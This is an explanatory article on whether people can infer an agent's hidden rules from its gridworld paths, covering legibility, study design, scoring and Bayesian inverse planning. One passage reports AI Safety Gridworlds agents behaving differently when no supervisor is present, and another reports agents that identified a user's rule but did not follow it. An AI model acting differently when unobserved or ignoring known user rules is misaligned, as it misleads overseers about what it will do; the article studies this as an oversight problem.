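# Can people infer an agent's hidden rules by watching its path? Human studies in gridworlds

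## What does it mean to infer an agent's rules from its path?

Rule inference from behaviour means watching what an agent does and trying to work out which rules it follows. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. Psychologists and computer scientists often study the problem in a gridworld, a small map of square cells on which an agent moves one step at a time. An observer sees the agent's path and tries to identify the rules behind it, such as which cells the agent will not enter or which cell it has to visit before it can finish. The observer may be a person or a program, depending on the study.

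Few experiments ask people for all of an agent's rules. Most human studies ask related questions, such as where the agent is heading or how much it dislikes mud, and answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer another.

### A robot and three colours

Suppose a robot has to cross the map below from start to goal. It can move up, down, left or right. Each move carries a small penalty, so the robot takes the shortest route its rules permit. It can always enter white cells, but its rules may forbid orange, purple or blue ones.

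| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 4 | white | white | white | white | white |
| Row 3 | white | white | blue | white | white |
| Row 2 | white | white | purple | white | white |
| Row 1 | start | white | orange | white | goal |

A rule set is the full list of rules an agent follows. With two options for each of three colours, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rule sets. The observer knows the map and the eight possible rule sets, but not which one the agent follows.

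Suppose the robot's rules are "avoid orange, ignore purple, avoid blue". The straight route along row 1 takes four moves but crosses orange, so the robot goes right, up, right, right, down, right, which takes six moves and crosses purple. This sequence of cells and actions is its trajectory, or path. A path becomes a demonstration when someone shows it to an observer who is meant to learn from it. Here the observer can infer that the robot avoids orange, because it would have had no reason to take two extra moves if it were free to enter orange. The observer can also infer that the robot is free to enter purple, because it did. The observer learns nothing about blue, because the robot had no use for the blue cell and would have taken the same path whether or not it could enter it. This leaves two of the eight possible rule sets, which differ only in how they treat blue.

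Other robots would tell the observer more or less on the same map. One that may enter orange walks straight along row 1, and then purple and blue both stay open, with four rule sets still in play. One that must avoid both orange and purple has to climb to row 3, or to row 4 if blue is off limits too, and either route settles all three colours. (The count assumes a robot that never errs; for one that does, the observer needs probabilities.)

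The colours come from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), in which sixty people walked a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles under all eight assignments of "safe" and "dangerous" to the colours. The participants produced the paths, and an algorithm made inferences from them. Entering a dangerous tile also lost a participant two points, but it was not forbidden.

A prohibition is a rule against entering a cell or taking an action. An obligation is a rule that something must happen, such as visiting a certain cell before the goal. Either can be hard or soft. An agent never breaks a hard rule, but it may choose to break a soft one and take a penalty. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022), for instance, attaches a penalty to each soft constraint and has the agent keep their total low.

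Penalties of this kind belong to the agent's reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action according to how good it is for the agent. In a user study, *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), the agent got 4 points for a blue ball, 2 for a green one, −2 for a red one, −3 for entering lava and −0.1 for each step. Avoiding lava is therefore a soft rule, even though it looks like a hard one, because the agent scores higher by crossing one lava cell than by walking more than thirty extra steps around it.

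Reward numbers cannot always stand in for rules. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a requirement such as a car not hitting pedestrians is more natural as a hard constraint than as a penalty. They also point to tasks of the form "do this before that", which no assignment of numbers to single cells can express, because whether the agent has complied depends on where it has already been. "Visit purple before the goal" is a rule of this kind.

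The three-colour example has only prohibitions, which simplifies the problem considerably. An observer who thought obligations were also possible could conclude from the same six moves that the robot has to visit purple. An early norm-learning program made a similar mistake when it tried to infer both prohibitions and obligations from other agents' movements. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) reports that the program inferred false obligations when it had observed only a few runs.

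### Goal, rules, weights, next move

Someone watching the robot's six moves might be trying to work out where it is going, which rules it follows, how much weight it gives each cost, or what it will do next. These questions are easy to confuse, but a single path is enough to show how they differ.

A viewer might conclude that the robot was heading for the goal cell, that it must not enter orange cells, and that it may enter purple and blue ones. She is right about the goal but wrong about the rules, because blue is also forbidden. She can still predict the robot's next trip across the same map as well as someone who knows the true rules, since both rule sets produce the same routes there. Her mistake shows only in a transfer test, in which the observer predicts or chooses behaviour on a new map. If a blue cell lies on the direct route in the new map, she will expect the robot to walk through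 it, but the robot will go around.

A second viewer guesses blue correctly by luck and assumes all the rules are hard. He may still be wrong about the weights. The detour around orange added two moves, so avoiding orange was worth at least two moves to the robot. Both a hard prohibition and a penalty equal to three moves fit this. A robot with that penalty would make a two-move detour but cross the orange cell if the detour added four. Most people would describe both robots as "avoiding orange".

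The same path can also be explained by either a goal or a rule. If the goal cell were unmarked and the robot were stopped after two moves, right and then up, the upward move could mean that orange is forbidden, or that the robot is heading somewhere in the upper rows and orange is irrelevant. An agent's beliefs about the map also affect its path. In the human experiment in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), participants saw the paths of several people through grids with coloured goals and had to infer both the walkers' beliefs and their preferences. The grids contained notches that were hard to see, and a walker who missed them could think a goal was out of reach. A walker who passed up the pink goal might therefore have disliked pink, or might have thought it was unreachable.

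Studies differ in which of these things they measure. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) taught people how two robots behave and then had them predict the robots' actions in new environments. A participant could predict the next move without being able to state a single rule. Conversely, AI agents can identify a rule and still fail to follow it. *ICLWorld* (2026) gave agents computer and robot tasks that depended on a user's rule, and asked them a multiple-choice question about the rule before they acted. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of the questions correctly on computer tasks and 98.0% on robot tasks. Yet in 53–69% of cases agents identified the rule and then did not carry it out. People may well be different, but this result is a good reason not to treat a correct answer about a rule as proof that the observer can use it.

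### Legible paths and predictable paths

Legibility and predictability are two qualities of a path that come up throughout this literature. Legibility is how easily and correctly an observer infers an agent's goal or rules from its behaviour. Predictability is how well the behaviour matches the expectations of an observer who already knows the goal or rules. A path can have one of these qualities without the other.

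Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that legibility and predictability can conflict. An observer reasons from action to goal when judging legibility and from goal to action when judging predictability. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) give a fuller account in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*. Their example is a robot hand reaching for one of two objects that stand close together. If the hand goes straight to its target, it moves as anyone who knows the target would expect, but for much of the way a viewer who doesn't know the target can't tell which object the robot is reaching for. If the hand swings out to the side, away from the wrong object, the motion looks odd to someone who knows the target but reveals it early to someone who doesn't. Similarly, people's handwriting is clearer in a letter to a friend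 than in a diary.

They tested this on 432 people recruited online, with videos of a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a score that rewarded fast correct answers, the swinging reach averaged 6.75 and the direct reach 5.73, where random guessing would give 2.5. Others rated how well each motion matched what they had imagined, and the direct reach scored 0.8 higher on a seven-point scale. These effects are small, but HERB was an exception even so, since viewers found its direct reach no more expected than the swinging one. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought HERB would move, they got five different paths. One person thought its hand was too big and would knock over the other object. Whether a motion is predictable depends on what the viewer thinks is sensible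 for that body.

So far the hidden thing has been a goal, and hidden rules differ in one important respect. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) notes that legibility is most useful while the agent is still under way, since the final state may reveal the goal. The final state does not reveal the rules in the same way. When the three-colour robot reaches its goal, the question about blue is as open as it was at the start.

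The robot's six-move path is thus as predictable as possible to a person who knows its rules, but only partly legible. A robot that was allowed on blue could make its rules more legible by walking over the purple cell and then the blue one, which would take eight moves instead of six. A viewer who already knew the rules would wonder why it took the longer path. *The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) extends legibility from goal locations to agents that each prefer cells of a certain colour.

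### Why an untested rule is a problem

People who supervise an agent often have little to go on except its behaviour. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, participants gave feedback to a grid agent and then had to judge its updated behaviour from demonstrations. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) asked what human observers infer about an agent's learning, in one task on an 8×8 grid. Suppose a supervisor watches the three-colour robot make a hundred trips across the same map, and it stays off blue every time. The supervisor can't tell from these trips whether the robot has a rule about blue, even if the record seems reassuring, because a robot with no such rule would have made the same trips.

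*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) uses the term "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions" for behaviour that fits a rule nobody is following. Partly because of such behaviour, its simulated learner picked up too many norms. Current AI observers can also mistake a habit for a rule. *NormGym* (2026) took eight norms that the model GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly from other agents' behaviour and gave those agents an extra habit unrelated to the norm. The model did as well as before on most of the norms but worse on the two that forbade a door. In one of these, the other agents paused after every move, and the model took the pauses as a sign of queueing and right-of-way.

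Watching an agent repeat the same task does not help identify its rules. This is a long-known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that tries to recover an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) states that behaviour in a single task cannot identify the reward function, because infinitely many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

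Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016) observe in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an agent acts the same whether its rewards are counted in dollars or in cents. The ambiguity that matters is what they call experimental unidentifiability, where two really different explanations predict the same behaviour on the map at hand. In their example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a cell x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another cell, y, is rewarding too, and the agent passes through it whenever doing so makes the path no longer. Both explanations fit the agent's path in the first maze, but a maze with different walls can separate them. For the three-colour robot, the equivalent is to move the blue cell into row 1, in place of the orange one.

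Even a new map may not reveal an agent's rules, because the agent may behave differently when nobody is watching. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a map with a yellow tile on the short way to the goal. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile if a supervisor is present and nothing otherwise. The two learning programs they tested, both long superseded, took the short way when the supervisor was absent. A supervisor who saw only the supervised trips would have concluded that the programs had a rule against stepping on yellow.

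### Why researchers use grids

Leike and colleagues compare a gridworld to a chess board. Their maps are at most ten cells by ten, and the agent has four moves. In several maps, it gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step. They use such simple environments because these make the learning problem very simple and have fewer confounding factors. The second reason is stronger for studies of human observers. On a small grid, a researcher can list every candidate rule set, compute the best route under each, and know before the experiment starts which rules a path tests.

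A grid also lets researchers limit the influence of what people already know. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* used a taxi robot that loses points in mud and gains them at recharge stations, but showed participants yellow squares and green hexagons instead. Had participants seen mud, they could have guessed that the taxi should avoid it without watching its path.

Researchers still use grids to study AI agents as well. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) runs agents on five of the maps from *AI Safety Gridworlds* without telling them what is dangerous. It pairs these maps with five more realistic written scenarios, such as a database migration, that pose the same safety problems.

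Gridworlds leave out a lot. Leike and colleagues say their own maps miss every problem that comes from the complexity of hard tasks, and that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none. A marker on a grid also has no gaze or hesitation for a human observer to read, and no hand that might be too big, as HERB's was. The observer usually sees the entire map, and the experimenter has often supplied the candidate set, the list of possible goals or rule sets to choose from. The viewer of the three-colour robot, for example, starts with eight possibilities, one of which is certain to be right, whereas someone supervising a delivery robot in a hospital has to come up with the possibilities first.

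## How do researchers test whether people have understood the rules?

Before showing anyone a grid, a researcher testing whether people can infer the three-colour robot's rules from its path has to choose the rule sets, produce the paths, and decide what to tell participants, how they will answer, and how to score them. Any of these decisions can raise or lower the result even if people's understanding stays the same.

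In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2021) used the same soft rules about coloured tiles as in *Showing versus Doing*. This time, other people watched the paths, judged whether each colour was safe or dangerous, and rated their confidence.

### Rule sets and paths

When all eight rule sets are used, each colour is forbidden in exactly half of them, so a participant who gives the same answer every time scores 50%. If the researcher had used only the three rule sets with a single forbidden colour, a participant who called every colour allowed, without watching anything, would have judged 67% of the colours correctly but never got a whole rule set right.

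The paths can come from people or from a planner, a program that computes the best route. *Evaluating Critical Points in Trajectories* (Li, Scalise and colleagues, 2017) used a planner to test terrain preferences, with a robot that crossed a park of grass and rock. With a planner, the researcher knows the reason for every step. But when several routes are equally good, the planner picks one arbitrarily, so a viewer may find meaning in a turn that has none. On one map, Li and colleagues placed a rock tile to force a turn, but this left nine other routes as good as the one they wanted to show, so they added a second rock tile to rule those out.

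In *Communication in Action*, 58 people practised with all eight rule sets and then produced eight paths each, for a total of 464 demonstrations. Half of them simply did the task, and half tried to show a partner which colours were safe. Human paths are closer to what an observer of real people would see, but they are messier. In the same task, Ho and colleagues found that some people took more than 25 steps. If a walker steps on a dangerous tile by mistake, the researcher has to mark an observer wrong for concluding that the colour is safe, even though the observer reasoned well.

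Even when a map has only one best path, more than one rule set may produce it. The robot's six-move path from the previous section fits two rule sets that have different rules about blue, so a yes-or-no question about blue would only measure guessing. The researcher can catch this in advance by computing the best path under every rule set and counting how many give the path she plans to show. If two do, she can add a map that tests blue or accept "can't tell" as the right answer.

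### What to tell participants

Participants are usually told a good deal before they see the first path. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, told 216 people which features of the map gained or lost the robot points, but left them to work out how much each one counted. The instructions in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* explained that a walker always picks the goal of their favourite colour if they think they can reach it. They also warned that walkers might overlook the notches, and participants practised before the real paths began. Doing well under such instructions shows that people can choose among explanations of a given form, but not that they would have thought of that form themselves.

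The drawings on the map can also give people clues about the rules. *Can you see how I learn?* redrew a grid that had an elf, ice and holes as a room with a cleaning robot, a white floor and vases. People already know that a robot should not run into a vase. Lee and colleagues used abstract shapes and colours, as in the taxi experiment. The redrawn room may be a better test of how people would supervise a household robot, but it makes it harder to tell what they learned from watching.

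A comprehension check guards against misread instructions. In *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), 102 people moved through a grid while avoiding a virtual robot. They first read a description of the robot's behavior and answered a question about it. Those who answered incorrectly had to return to the description and try again until they got it right. In a study of hidden rules, the check could cover the penalty for each move and whether participants know that the robot takes the shortest permitted route. A participant who thinks the robot moves at random has no reason to infer a rule from a detour, and without a check, researchers would mistake this misunderstanding for a failure of inference. Participants with unlimited retries can still pass the check by trial and error.

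Earlier trials also teach people what to look for, which is the main worry about within-subject designs, where each participant goes through every condition. Li and colleagues showed 90 people the same 16 maps in the same order. This design needs few participants and compares each person with themselves, but by the last map people had already answered questions about grass and rock fifteen times. Because the order was fixed, any benefit of practice can't be separated from the differences between maps. A between-subject design avoids this problem by showing each person only one condition, but it needs more participants. Lee and colleagues combined the two designs. They assigned each participant to only one of four ways of selecting demonstrations, because people can't unlearn what an earlier set taught them, but gave everyone easy, medium and hard test maps. They also varied the order of the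 three tasks.

### Ways to answer

The simplest way to collect an answer is to have participants pick a rule set from a list, but this method is also the easiest to design badly. Suppose a participant who has watched the six-move path gets a list of four rule sets, and only "avoid orange, ignore purple, avoid blue" fits what she saw. She can pick the right answer every time by ruling out the other three. She will also be right about blue, even though the path contains no evidence about it, because the only option that fits the path includes the correct rule for blue. If the list had all eight rule sets, two would fit the path, and she would have to guess between them and would be right half the time.

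A complete list still helps her, because she learns from it that the rules are only about entering cells of certain colours. Without it, she might have decided that the robot likes purple or dislikes long straight lines, and never thought about blue.

Asking people to judge each rule separately, as in *Communication in Action*, shows which rule they missed. But it hints at the rules nearly as much as a full list does, since a question about blue draws attention to a cell that the robot never entered. Free text gives participants the fewest hints, but the answers can be ambiguous. Someone who writes "it avoids orange" may believe that blue is allowed, may not have considered blue, or may have left it out to save effort. Someone also has to sort the answers into categories. Li and colleagues asked for written explanations but left the results out of their paper for lack of space. In *Selective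 imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (2023), participants had to write at least 100 characters, but only once, after six levels, so it would be difficult to match an explanation to a particular path.

Another approach is a transfer test, in which people predict the agent's path on a new map. People can predict the right path from a wrong idea of the rules, and Lee and colleagues chose their test maps with this in mind. They assumed that a participant who had watched all the demonstrations would know at least whether each feature was good or bad for the robot. They then estimated how many of the reward weights consistent with that knowledge would lead to the correct path, and counted a map as easier when more of them did. Participants drew the best path on 86% of the easy maps, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. Because the same people took all these tests after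 the same demonstrations, a success rate on new maps is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers picked the maps.

The choice of maps can even reverse a comparison between two ways of selecting demonstrations. Lee and colleagues tested demonstrations selected to differ from what a viewer would expect. People did better with these than with the standard selection on hard maps (44% against 37%) but worse on easy maps (83% against 90%), and there was no significant difference overall.

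Wrong predictions can also show what a participant believes about the rules, and this information is lost if they are only marked incorrect. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) compares each wrong path with the correct one to work out which reward weights the learner might be assuming. If the robot would make a two-move detour around mud and the participant draws a line straight through it, she probably thinks the penalty for crossing mud is smaller than the penalty for two extra moves.

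Researchers can also ask participants to act on the rules. In *Exploring How Information Shapes Human Inference From Demonstrations* (2024), participants watched demonstrations and then steered the robot themselves, once on the layout they had seen and once on a different layout with the same rewards. A person may succeed on the familiar layout by copying. On the changed layout, the researchers could start people from cells where different theories of how they learn predict different moves. However, people's actions also depend on what they want. Participants in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* watched several agents each walk to a gem and then walked to a gem of their own choice. Someone who knows which gem an agent prefers may still want another one. To test understanding this way, researchers would have to pay people according to the agent's rewards.

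Finally, researchers can ask people how well they think they have understood. These ratings are worth recording alongside accuracy but can't replace it. They carry some information, since confidence was lower on harder maps in the study by Lee and colleagues (a correlation of −0.36 with difficulty). But confidence can also rise when accuracy falls. On paths with two turns, Li and colleagues added four places where the robot had to cross terrain it disliked. The score for the paths that participants then drew fell from 0.81 to 0.62, while their average confidence rose from 3.27 to 3.56 on a five-point scale.

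### Scoring

The same answers can get different scores depending on whether researchers count individual rules or whole rule sets. With three yes-or-no rules, a person who guesses will, on average, get 50% of the rules right but only 12.5% of the rule sets completely right (0.5³ = 0.125). If people get 80% of the rules right and their errors are independent, they will get only about 51% of the rule sets completely right (0.8³ = 0.512).

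Errors are often not independent, though. Suppose 60% of participants understand everything and the other 40% guess. They also average 80% per rule, but 65% of them get the whole set right. With an average of 80% per rule, the share of participants who get the whole set right can be anywhere from 40%, if nobody makes more than one mistake, to 80%, if a fifth get all three rules wrong. Readers can't work out this share from a study that reports only the score per rule. The whole-set score matters more if a supervisor has to rely on all the rules at once, while the score per rule is better for finding out where people go wrong.

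Neither score shows whether people made good use of what they saw, so researchers need an ideal observer for comparison. Ho and colleagues' version starts with equal probabilities for all the candidates, multiplies each by the probability that an agent with those rewards would take the observed path, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the three-colour example, if the robot never errs, the six-move path reveals the rules for orange and purple but leaves blue as a 50/50 guess. The ideal observer's expected score is then 83% per colour and 50% for whole sets. The straight path through orange leaves two colours to guess, which lowers those figures to 67% and 25%. A group of people who score 70% per colour have therefore missed something if they saw the six-move path, but have done slightly better than the evidence allows if they saw the straight one, either by luck or because they had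 a hint from somewhere else.

*Communication in Action* compared people with model observers. The models assigned a probability to each of the eight rule sets, and the researchers converted these into a probability for each colour to match what the participants had judged.

Paths that participants draw need a different score. Lee and colleagues marked each path as optimal or not. Li and colleagues gave partial credit by dividing the cost of the best path by the cost of the participant's path. In their park, a preferred tile cost 1 and an avoided tile cost 10. If the best path crosses ten preferred tiles, replacing one of them with an avoided tile raises the cost from 10 to 19 and lowers the score to 0.53. Participants averaged between 0.83 and 0.99 when the robot had no preference, but these high scores are weak evidence of understanding. All tiles cost the same in that case, so any shortest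 route gets a perfect score, and a person can draw one without having understood anything about the robot.

### Sanneman and Shah's four measures

In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) proposed using four formats together, since each one misses something. They studied reward functions that add up weighted features, so their measures fit soft rules better than hard ones.

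In free response, participants describe in their own words what the robot takes into account and how important each factor is. In feature sub-selection, they choose the relevant features from a list that also contains irrelevant ones, and assign weights. These irrelevant features make the list less of a giveaway. For both measures, a researcher turns the answer into a set H of features and pairwise comparisons, such as "orange matters more than blue", and compares it with the robot's true set R:

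score = |H ∩ R| / |H ∪ R|

The score is the number of items the two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose the robot loses 3 points on orange, 1 on blue and none on purple. R then has three items: orange, blue, and "orange matters more than blue". A participant who names both colours but reverses their order shares two items out of four and scores 0.5. One who names only orange scores 1/3. One who names orange and purple, and ranks orange higher, scores 1/5, so adding a wrong colour gives a lower score than leaving it out.

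The other two measures concern behaviour. In preference elicitation, participants see several paths and pick the best one, and the score is the share of questions they answer correctly. In best demonstration, they produce the path they think is best for the robot, and the score is

1 − (R(best path) − R(participant's path)) / R(best path)

where R(path) is the total reward for a path. This formula needs some care on a grid. Suppose each move costs 1, the best path takes six moves and the participant's takes eight. If the goal is worth 100, the paths are worth 94 and 92 and the score is 0.98. If the goal is worth 10, they are worth 4 and 2, and the same mistake scores 0.5. With no reward at the goal the totals are −6 and −8, and the participant gets 1.33, which is more than the mark for a perfect answer.

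Sanneman and Shah add the first two scores to measure how well people know the features, the last two to measure how well they know the behaviour, and all the scores to get a total. The equal weights are questionable because guessing produces higher scores on some measures than on others. For example, if each preference question shows two paths, a participant who guesses will score 0.5 on average.

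The 2021 paper planned experiments but reported no data. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reported the experiments, in which people understood less and had a higher workload as the number of features grew. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) then tested the four measures on people and ran a factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which scores rise and fall together. The analysis found two components. One is how closely a person's features and weights match the agent's, and the other is how closely the behaviour they expect matches the agent's. This is a good reason to report the two sums separately and be wary of the total. It also supports the distinction between knowing a rule and predicting what an agent will do.

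### Paths that no legibility method produced

Some experiments test both the people watching and the method used to make the behaviour legible. Typically the researchers generate one path with their own method and another with an older one, then ask people to guess the robot's goal from each. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, object that comparing many methods this way takes too many experiments, since ten methods compared in pairs require 45. These experiments also tend to judge a method by a single movement between two fixed points, although robots need planners because nobody knows in advance where they will have to move.

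One suggestion is to create a set of paths without using any of the methods being tested. People guess the goal from each path once, and the share of correct guesses is that path's measured legibility. Each method then scores the same paths, and researchers check how well its ranking agrees with the ranking from people's guesses. They can reuse those guesses to test a new method without recruiting more participants.

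To test this, the researchers designed eight movements of a robot arm by hand, one of them deliberately confusing, and filmed the arm reaching for one of three objects. They cut each film at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the movement. Each of 640 online participants saw the four clips of one movement in order and named an object or chose "no answer" after each. Most of the ten methods' scores had correlations of around 0.5 or −0.5 with people's success. The correlations were negative for the methods based on rewards, because these penalise long paths, and a clip that shows more of the movement contains a longer path but is also easier to read. This suggests that the correlations partly reflect how much of the movement people had seen. In a second experiment, 102 people watched clips of a simulated arm that all stopped halfway, and the viewing angle changed how often they guessed correctly.

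This work was about goals, but the design would also suit hidden rules. A shared collection of gridworld paths, with people's judgements of each rule, would let researchers compare methods without recruiting new observers each time. Wallkotter and colleagues warn that their results depend on how varied the paths are, and this condition is hard to meet for rules. If blue doesn't lie on a useful route in any of the maps, researchers can't use the collection to test whether a method makes a rule about blue easier to see.

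## How much could a perfect observer learn from a path?

The three-colour robot never made a mistake, so an observer could cross out every rule set that did not fit its path. Most agents are less reliable. A robot may go the long way round because it planned badly, so a detour is evidence of a rule but not proof. The observer needs probabilities to work out how strong that evidence is.

Researchers usually work out what a path reveals by inverse planning, which starts from an agent's route and looks for the goals and rules that would make it sensible. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) used it to model how people infer goals. Scobee and Sastry used similar mathematics to infer hard rules in a gridworld, with a program as the observer.

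### Inverse planning step by step

The observer begins with a prior, the probability it assigns to each rule set before the agent moves. If each of the three colours is equally likely to be forbidden or allowed, independently of the others, each of the eight rule sets has a prior of 1/8.

Next, the observer works out how probable the path would be under each rule set. A common assumption is that agents usually take cheap routes and occasionally take expensive ones:

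P(path | rule set) = exp(−β × cost of the path) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(−β × cost) over all the routes that the rule set permits, and dividing by it makes their probabilities add up to 1. A route that breaks a hard rule has zero probability. The rationality parameter β (beta) describes how reliably the agent takes the lower-cost route. If β is 0, the agent picks a permitted route at random, and as β grows, the agent comes closer to always taking the lowest-cost one. Baker and colleagues apply the same idea to each move instead of the whole route.

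Bayes' rule then combines the two:

P(rule set | path) = P(path | rule set) × P(rule set) / P(path)

P(path) is the same for every rule set, so dividing by it only makes the results add up to 1.

This observer is perfect only in that nobody could do better with the same assumptions. If its prior, β or candidate set is wrong, its conclusions can be wrong too.

### The three-colour example with an unreliable robot

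Suppose the robot is on a simpler map with only two routes worth considering. The short route takes four steps and crosses one orange tile. The detour takes six steps, all on white. The map also has purple and blue tiles, but neither route goes near them. Each step costs 1, β is 1, and each colour is forbidden with a prior probability of 0.5.

A robot that may enter orange takes the detour with probability exp(−6) / (exp(−4) + exp(−6)) ≈ 0.12. A robot that must avoid orange has to take the detour, so the probability is 1. If the observer sees the detour, then

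P(orange forbidden | detour) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.12) ≈ 0.89

One detour is therefore fairly strong evidence about orange. But the path didn't test purple or blue, so even if the robot's full rule set is "avoid orange, ignore purple, avoid blue", a perfect observer would give it a probability of only 0.89 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.22. The other three rule sets that forbid orange are equally probable. If forced to guess, the observer would get 63% of the colours and 22% of the whole rule sets right on average.

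We can also measure the amount learned in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The three colours account for three bits in total. Before the robot sets off, the observer can expect to learn about 0.73 of a bit from one trip across this map, all of it about orange.

A second detour, on a fresh map with the same costs, raises the probability that orange is forbidden to about 0.99. The probability of the correct rule set still can't exceed 0.25, however many more times the robot avoids orange, so the observer needs maps where purple and blue lie on useful routes. With two detours around orange, two around blue and one walk across purple, that probability would reach 0.97. An agent trying to make its rules clear could choose paths that show the rules for more than one colour at a time.

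The second map should differ from the first because the calculation treats the robot's errors on different trips as independent. If its planner is biased toward the upper rows, the robot may make the same detour every time on the first map, whether or not it has a rule about orange.

The probability of 0.89 depends on the assumptions. With β at 2 it rises to 0.98, and with β at 0.5 it falls to 0.79. Even at β = 0 it is 0.67, since a robot that picks at random is more likely to take the detour when it has no other choice. Longer detours are stronger evidence. If the detour took eight steps instead of six, the probability would be 0.98. If there were five equally good six-step detours, seeing the robot take one would give a probability of only 0.71, because a robot free to enter orange would have more ways to take a detour by chance.

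The prior matters at least as much. An observer who thinks that rules about floor colours are rare might start at 0.1 instead of 0.5. One detour would raise that to 0.48, and she would need a second to reach 0.89. So two people can watch the same path, reason equally well and disagree about whether the robot has a rule.

### Rules that the path does not test

The probability that purple is forbidden stayed at exactly 0.5 because neither route crossed a purple tile. On most maps, however, some route would cross one, even if it was a poor route. Suppose there is also a ten-step route that crosses purple. If purple is allowed, the robot had one more route to choose from, so the detour it took was slightly less probable. This raises the probability that purple is forbidden to 0.504.

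An observer who works with probabilities can ignore such a small change, but it matters to a program that reports only the most likely rule set. Scobee and Sastry's method looks for the rules that make the demonstrations most probable. This favours prohibitions, because each one the agent happened to respect removes competing routes. They note that, with no limit on the candidates, the best answer would always be to forbid everything the agent did not do. Their program therefore adds one rule at a time and stops when the next one improves the fit too little.

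Even so, it can miss real rules and find false ones. Given 100 demonstrations by simulated agents on a 9×9 grid, the program missed a rule against moving diagonally up and to the left. The agents were travelling from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, so they would rarely have moved that way even without the rule. Scobee and Sastry also gave the program the paths of 16 volunteers who had walked around an obstacle on the floor. It detected the obstacle but wrongly marked three other cells as forbidden. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) reports a similar error on another grid. The sixth rule its program added was false and lay at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered, while the program missed the real rules outside that area.

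### Keeping a rule and breaking it

With a hard rule, a single violation outweighs any amount of compliance. Each detour around orange brings the probability that orange is forbidden closer to 1 without reaching it, but if the robot crosses orange once, the probability drops to zero. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) points out that if even one demonstration violates a rule set, that set does worse than no rules.

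This is a problem when the demonstrations come from people, who make mistakes. One careless step in a hundred good demonstrations is enough to stop Scobee and Sastry's program from learning a rule, a drawback they acknowledge. The observer can instead allow for accidents. If a robot that is supposed to avoid orange steps onto it by accident 5% of the time, one crossing lowers the probability of the rule from 0.5 to about 0.05.

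A soft rule changes the calculation more thoroughly. Suppose that crossing orange carries a penalty of 2. For a robot with this rule, the short route costs 4 + 2 = 6, the same as the detour, so it takes each of them half the time. The probabilities that the robot has a rule about orange are then as follows:

| What the observer has seen | Hard rule | Soft rule, penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
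| One detour | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Detours on two maps | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| One crossing | 0 | 0.36 |
| Crossings on two maps | 0 | 0.24 |

Crossing orange lowers the probability of the soft rule but doesn't refute it. A detour is now stronger evidence than a crossing, because a robot with the rule still crosses often, but a robot without it rarely takes the detour. After one detour, the observer would have to see three crossings before "no rule" became the more likely explanation.

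A more reliable robot would not help the observer much here. Even if it always took a best route, a crossing would lower the probability only to 0.33, because the two routes are equally good under the rule. The size of the penalty matters more. With a penalty of 10, one crossing brings the probability below 0.001, so the soft rule is almost as easy to refute as a hard one.

An observer usually doesn't know in advance whether a rule is hard or soft. Suppose she gives equal priors to a hard rule, a soft rule with a penalty of 2, and no rule. If the robot makes a detour on one map and crosses orange on the next, she should assign a probability of 0.70 to the soft rule and 0.30 to no rule. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) describes a program for cases like this, which learns from groups of demonstrations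 that a user has ranked and can infer constraints of different severity. The same reasoning would apply to many social norms, which people occasionally break without abandoning them.

### How closely people match these models

The best-known tests of whether inverse planning explains human judgement are about goals. In the first experiment by Baker and colleagues, 16 people watched a dot cross a grid of 17 by 9 squares with goals marked A, B and C. The instructions described each dot as an intelligent alien heading for a goal. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

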